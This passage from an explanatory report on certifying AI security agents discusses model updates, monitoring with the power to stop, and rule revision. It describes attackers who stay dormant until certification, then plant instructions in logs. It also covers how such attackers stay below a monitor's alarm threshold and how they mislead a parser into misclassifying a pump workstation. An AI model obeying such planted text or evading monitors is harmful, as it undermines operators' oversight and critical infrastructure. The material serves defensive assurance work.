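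In three cases, some of the change came from models that no longer stated an answer within the permitted length. A defending agent with the same problem would fail as four of Barbieri and colleagues' trials did, by giving the parser no valid report. According to the fault-tolerant control tutorial, broken output formats are more likely after an update than worse reasoning, and easier to detect automatically. The tutorial recommends recording the model's identifier with every decision and replaying recorded incidents at every update. The test should compare the resulting actions, not the wording. The new model can describe the malware on WS-14 differently, provided it still asks to isolate WS-14.

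Prompts also go out of date. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) examined rules that a developer had added to a coding agent's instructions after particular mistakes. In a replay on a newer model, three of four mistakes did not recur, with or without the added rule. Four mistakes from one project are little evidence, but it is easy to follow the paper's recommendation to record which model each instruction was written for and set a date to test it again. An instruction that stopped the utility's old model from raising false alarms might make the new one ignore real malware.

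### An attacker who waits

Even if the utility froze every part of the chain, the attacker could still change tactics. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) calculates how much harm an attacker can do by staying dormant until the assessor has issued a certificate. Singh compares this tactic to the cars that ran cleanly during emissions tests but polluted on the road.

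The result uses four quantities:

- H is the number of times the system is used after certification without anyone inspecting the outcome.
- v is the chance that a use ends in a harmful event while the attacker is active.
- p is the same chance when nobody is attacking.
- γ is the largest acceptable chance that the assessor fails to certify a system that nobody is attacking. Such a system must therefore pass with a probability of at least 1 − γ.

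Then, for any assessment method, there is an attacker who causes at least this much extra harm on average:

```
expected extra harmful events ≥ H × (v − p) × (1 − γ)
```

The proof is short:

1. While the attacker is dormant, the assessor's observations follow exactly the same probabilities as they would without an attacker. The assessor therefore issues the certificate with the same probability, at least 1 − γ.
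2. After that, the attacker becomes active. Each use now causes a harmful event with probability v instead of p, which adds v − p events on average.
3. There are H such uses if the assessor issues the certificate, and none if not. Multiplying the three terms gives the bound.

Suppose the utility's agent handles 6,000 alerts in the month after certification. With no attacker, it takes a wrong action on one in 1,000 alerts, so the utility would expect six wrong actions that month. An attacker who plants text in the logs can raise the rate to one in 20. If the assessor passes at least 95% of unattacked systems, the expected harm is at least 6,000 × (0.05 − 0.001) × 0.95, or about 279 extra wrong actions.

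Running 3 million test alerts instead of 3,000 would support a much stronger claim about ordinary alerts under the 3/n rule, but it wouldn't reduce the 279. Strong claims also require a lot of testing. In one of Singh's robot tasks, 45% of ordinary episodes contained the event being counted. An assessor would need about 22,942 episodes on average to rule out a rise of one percentage point, and the experiment was limited to 40.

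Two assessors who pass the same share of systems can still leave their customers exposed to different amounts of harm if one certifies earlier than the other. Suppose an assessor plans to watch 3,000 alerts but is satisfied after 1,000 and stops. The attacker can then use the other 2,000. At a rate of one wrong action per 20 alerts, that means about 100 wrong actions, including the two or so that would have happened anyway. Waiting until the end of the planned assessment prevents those 100 wrong actions but not the 279 that follow.

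The theorem assumes that the dormant attacker leaves no trace in anything the assessor observes, knows when the certificate has been issued, and keeps their access afterwards. It also assumes that nobody inspects the later uses or withdraws the certificate. An outsider who can write to the utility's logs leaves no trace by sending nothing, and may learn from the vendor's press release that the certificate has been issued. The utility fully controls only inspection and withdrawal.

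The formula also gives a good reason to keep the deterministic half of the chain. Suppose the harmful event is isolating a pump workstation without approval. If the policy check is correct and every command passes through it, v and p are both zero, so the attacker gains nothing by waiting. But the rules permit isolating office machines, so v can be large when the harmful event is isolating one of those by mistake.

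### The experiments

Singh tried the strategy in a simulation in which language models plan the movements of cooperating robots. The harmful event was a plan that brought two robots closer than a set distance; the experiment did not measure collisions. The attacker could suppress feedback that a plan was unsafe. In one run, the attacker stayed dormant until certification, which took three episodes, and became active in the fifth. The harmful event then occurred in 34 of the 36 episodes after certification.

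Three episodes were enough because the test was only meant to rule out an event rate of 88%, which Singh does not propose as a safety threshold. The event also occurred in 22.5% of ordinary calibration episodes, so about eight of the 36 might have had it without an attack.

An experiment with AgentDojo's banking tasks measured the attacker's effect more cleanly. Singh took 48 assessments that had ended in a certificate and continued each one twice with the same four tasks, once with the attack and once without. The agent violated a security goal in 96 of 192 attacked tasks and in none of the 191 unattacked tasks that finished. Even if the one unattacked task that timed out counts as a violation, the attack added 1.98 violations per four tasks on average, with a 95% interval from 1.67 to 2.29. The agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small, old model. A current model would probably have a lower v,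 but the formula would still apply.

Keeping the certification date secret may not help much. In another experiment, a language model played the attacker and got only an unreliable hint before each task, a message reading "review" 80% of the time during the assessment and 20% of the time afterwards. On average, it put the chance that certification had passed at 7% during the assessment and 74% afterwards. It caused 2.07 violations per run, compared with 1.41 when the hints were random. But some tasks had no clear outcome, and if those are counted in the most pessimistic way, the difference could be due to chance.

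### Monitoring with the power to stop

Singh proposes continued monitoring, so that the certificate can be withdrawn. After every use, a monitor checks whether the record so far suggests that harmful events are occurring more often than an accepted reference rate. It averages over many possible higher rates because an attacker could stay below the level that a monitor tuned to one rate would detect. If the record becomes, for example, 20 times more likely under the higher rates than under the reference rate, the monitor stops the agent permanently. With that threshold, the chance of ever stopping an unattacked agent is at most 5%, if its true rate does not exceed the reference rate.

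With the utility's numbers, such a monitor would usually stop the agent after two or three wrong actions, long before the 279th. A careful attacker would act less often to avoid the alarm. Singh proves that the harm above the reference rate then grows no faster than roughly the square root of the number of uses, instead of in proportion to it. In one robot setting, the best possible attack caused 13.7 excess events in 100 episodes, compared with 35.2 under a monitor tuned to a single rate.

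Singh also tested the monitor on 48 deployments of 24 tasks each, against an attacker who knew its rule and could see its current reading. Violations fell from 12.00 to 3.81 per deployment. The monitor stopped 45 of the 48 attacked deployments and raised no alarm in 48 unattacked ones. But the average number of tasks run also fell, from 24.00 to 12.21. At the original rate of one violation per two tasks, 12.21 tasks would have produced about six violations, so most of the improvement came from running fewer tasks.

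This remedy is harder to use with a defending agent. The monitor needs somebody trustworthy to report quickly which actions were wrong. Staff will complain about a wrongly isolated computer, but nobody complains about an intruder the agent missed. If two or three wrong isolations shut the agent down for good, an attacker can also provoke them and then break in. The utility could respond to an alarm by limiting the agent to opening tickets and imposing ten-minute blocks, but Singh's guarantee would then cover only the actions the agent could no longer take.

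*Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* describes a different kind of monitoring that aviation engineers use, called drift monitoring, which checks whether a model's inputs and outputs in service are moving away from those seen in training. It could reveal that the utility has installed new pump controllers whose logs differ from those in training, but it would probably miss an attack that consists of one sentence planted among thousands of normal log entries. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires more oversight of AI that keeps learning in operation than of AI that finishes learning beforehand.

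### Continuous authorization

An authorization to operate traditionally lasts up to three years, so it can easily outlast several versions of a model. In September 2025, the US Department of War (2025), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, announced a Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct to replace what it called "snapshot in time" assessments. The construct has five phases (design, build, test, onboard and operations) and ten principles, including automation, critical controls, and continuous monitoring and authorization. Monitoring starts at deployment and feeds real-time dashboards.

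In GovCIO Media & Research's *New DOW Cyber Construct Aims for ‘Machine-Speed’ Defense*, Navy official Shery Thomas says the biggest hurdle is getting people to stop thinking in terms of a three-year approval. Thomas also wants systems to respond to an anomaly on their own to "lower the temperature" until a human takes over, which is close to the utility's idea of taking a reversible step first.

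*Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, a chart from the Department of Defense's chief information officer, allows the team that monitors a system to take it on only partially, with isolation, new sensors and an additional risk review. An official could treat a chain this way after a model update, leaving the agent connected but disabling its more dangerous actions until the new tests are complete.

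However, the announcement contains no rule for updates to AI models. A dashboard that reports missing patches and open ports can show no problems while a new model follows planted instructions that the old one ignored. Continuous authorization addresses Singh's argument only if the monitoring covers the agent's wrong actions and someone can withdraw the agent's authority within hours.

### Reassessing only what changed

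If every change meant a full reassessment, the utility would probably stop updating the system or stop reporting changes to the assessor. Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026), in *Software-Defined Defence*, describe the same problem in military equipment, where a vehicle may last for decades while its software changes every few days or weeks. They recommend incremental certification, in which the assessor rechecks only the parts of the assurance argument that depend on the changed module. This requires modules with documented interfaces, links from each claim to its evidence, and software that can work out what a change affects. It also requires people in the process, partly for accountability and liability. They set a demonstration as a goal for 2027 to 2029, so an assessor can't offer incremental certification as a standard service today.

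Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (AAAI-26) shows how software could keep an assurance case up to date. Each claim includes a property, a measured value, the test conditions and the exact component it covers. A cryptographic hash identifies the component. This is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Claims can depend on other claims, so the case forms a network.

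At the utility, the claim "no pump isolation without approval" would depend on a solver result tied to the hash of the policy file. If someone adds the exception for critical alerts, the hash no longer matches. The software then marks the solver result and every claim that depends on it as out of date, and blocks the new policy until the solver has run again. Claims about the engine remain valid. This works well for files that the utility holds, but with a supplier's cloud model the utility has no file to hash and has to trust a version name.

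Zhao illustrates the framework with a chatbot that answers questions using 8,000 documents that are 95% accurate. The owner adds 2,000 documents that are 80% accurate, and the framework calculates the new accuracy as a weighted average, 92%, without rechecking any document. That is reasonable for averages, but a certifier shouldn't accept such shortcuts for safety claims, because Delattre and colleagues showed that these claims don't always combine.

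Later, monitoring shows that the chatbot's error rate has risen from 2% to 5%. Under the rules, the system sends an alert at 3% and automatically returns to the previous version above 4%. Returning to the previous version is probably the wrong response here. Zhao suggests that errors rose because users had started asking about topics that the documents barely covered, and an older version is unlikely to cover them any better.

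Going back to an earlier version may not undo everything either. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that an agent's memories, search indexes and learned skills can preserve an update's influence after its code is removed. If the utility's agent writes notes after each incident, the old model will read the new one's notes. The utility would need to restore the notes from the same date as the model.

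Zhao accepts that software can't judge everything and adds a human expert's signed statement, which the automatic checks cannot replace. The utility managers' approval of the pump rule should be a statement of this kind.

### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration lets the maker of a medical device that uses AI seek authorisation for expected updates in advance. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan with its application for the device. The plan describes the changes the maker intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and how the changes could affect safety. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. Any other significant change still needs a review.

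The utility and its assessor could agree on a similar plan for model updates. It might allow a new version from the same supplier, with the same tools and prompt, if the agent makes no wrong proposals on 3,000 fresh alerts and resists two days of new attacks by testers. They would also agree on what happens if the new version fails, and the supplier would have to keep the old version available for long enough. The utility doesn't control the model it updates, as medical device makers usually do, so it should settle these terms in its contract with the supplier.

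Such a plan shouldn't promise that everything else stays the same. In one test in *Where Did the Update Go?*, even control updates with almost no effect changed too many answers for anyone to certify a 10% limit. A promise about which structured requests the agent makes, and against which targets, is easier to test and closer to what the utility cares about.

*Recursive Governance* proposes a stricter rule. When a supplier releases a new version, the organisation suspends the agent, discards the old record of normal behaviour, tests the agent again and reinstates it only if it passes. The two highest-risk tiers of agents get no exceptions. This is sensible for an agent that approves loans, but suspending an agent that defends a network leaves the network less protected, and anyone who reads the supplier's release notes can guess when that will happen. The utility should keep the old version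 running during the tests if it can, and otherwise use its fallbacks.

### Rules that change with experience

The policy also has to change, because nobody can foresee every situation. Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *VEPA*, describe a system, developed mainly at Google, that revises its own rules during use. It separates proposing a rule from checking it and from putting it into effect:

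1. A small language model, the parser, turns each event into a record with fixed fields, such as the action, the recipient and the sensitivity of the data.
2. The active rules allow or refuse the event. If no rule applies, they give no answer and a fallback decides.
3. People report which decisions were right. A larger language model proposes changes to the rules to correct the mistakes.
4. Ordinary software rejects any proposal with an invalid rule, or with two rules that give opposite answers to the same event.
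5. From the remaining proposals, the software picks the one with the best balance between fixing mistakes and preserving correct decisions.
6. A new rule takes effect only after enough past events support it, and it loses its effect if later events contradict it.

A rule needs 13 supporting events if none contradicts it, about 32 if one does and about 51 if two do. These numbers come from a lenient setting, which requires only that the rule's error rate is more likely than not to be below 5%. By the 3/n rule, 13 events without an error show with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 23%. To show with 95% confidence that it is below 5%, the same method would need 58 supporting events and no contradictions. Nguyen and colleagues let the user choose the setting, and a utility should choose a stricter one for rules that allow actions than for rules that refuse them.

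On a mixture of three benchmarks, VEPA reached an F1 score of about 0.86, against 0.80 and 0.78 for two systems that store lessons as ordinary text. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and here balances wrong permissions against wrong refusals. Removing the check in step 4 lowered the score by 0.13, while activating every rule immediately lowered it by only 0.03. By the final round, the rules covered between 80% and 89% of events on the individual benchmarks. These are good results for a system that started with no rules, but a score of 0.86 still means far too many mistakes for controlling pumps.

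The software's verification guarantees only that the rules are valid and don't contradict each other. Preserving earlier correct decisions is a goal that is balanced against fixing mistakes, so a revision could weaken the approval rule for pumps if it corrected enough other errors. The utility could prevent this by keeping the pump rules where VEPA can't change them and having a solver check every revision against them.

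The parser is a harder problem. Nguyen and colleagues state that their guarantees begin only after parsing, so they don't cover planted text that leads the parser to record WS-14 as an office machine. Missing data also causes trouble, because the parser writes "unknown" when it can't fill in a field, and a condition such as "the machine type is not pump workstation" then counts as true unless the rule's writer has excluded "unknown" too. The utility should take the target and its type from records that the agent can't influence, and use the parser only for fields that no trusted record supplies.

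### Which changes need a person?

Software can reasonably approve a change if it can check everything that matters about the change, or if the change only reduces the agent's authority. A person should approve any change that increases the agent's authority or depends on what the managers want.

| Change | Who could approve it | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A stricter rule | Software | A solver shows that the new rules allow nothing the old ones refused, and still allow every action on a list of necessary ones |
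| A looser rule | A named manager | The manager sees examples of requests that the change would newly allow |
| A new workstation | Software | The engine treats it as a pump workstation until someone has inspected it |
| A new model version, for tickets and ten-minute blocks | Software | The version passes the tests in a plan approved in advance |
| A new model version, for isolating pump workstations | The accrediting official | An assessor reviews new attack tests and the expected number of approval requests |
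| A new tool | The accrediting official | Safety engineers look for new ways to cause harm |
| Less authority after an alarm | Software, at once | Only a person can restore the authority |

The list of necessary actions in the first row plays the same part as the "floors" in AutoCedar.

When the supplier's update arrives, the utility could therefore let the new version open tickets and place short blocks as soon as it passes the agreed tests. The old version would keep handling requests about pumps until the official had read the assessor's results. Running both versions at once is awkward and costs more, but the utility wouldn't have to suspend the defence or trust an untested model with the pumps.

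All of this depends on somebody noticing a change, but nobody tells the utility when a contractor plugs in a forgotten cable or an attacker invents a new method. Evidence that such events can undermine needs an expiry date, even if nothing seems to have changed. The proof about the pump rule can remain valid until someone edits the rules, the schema or the engine. Results from the search for routes around the enforcement point might remain valid for six months, or until the next known change to the network. Attack tests on the agent should probably expire soonest, because attackers keep developing new methods after the tests end.
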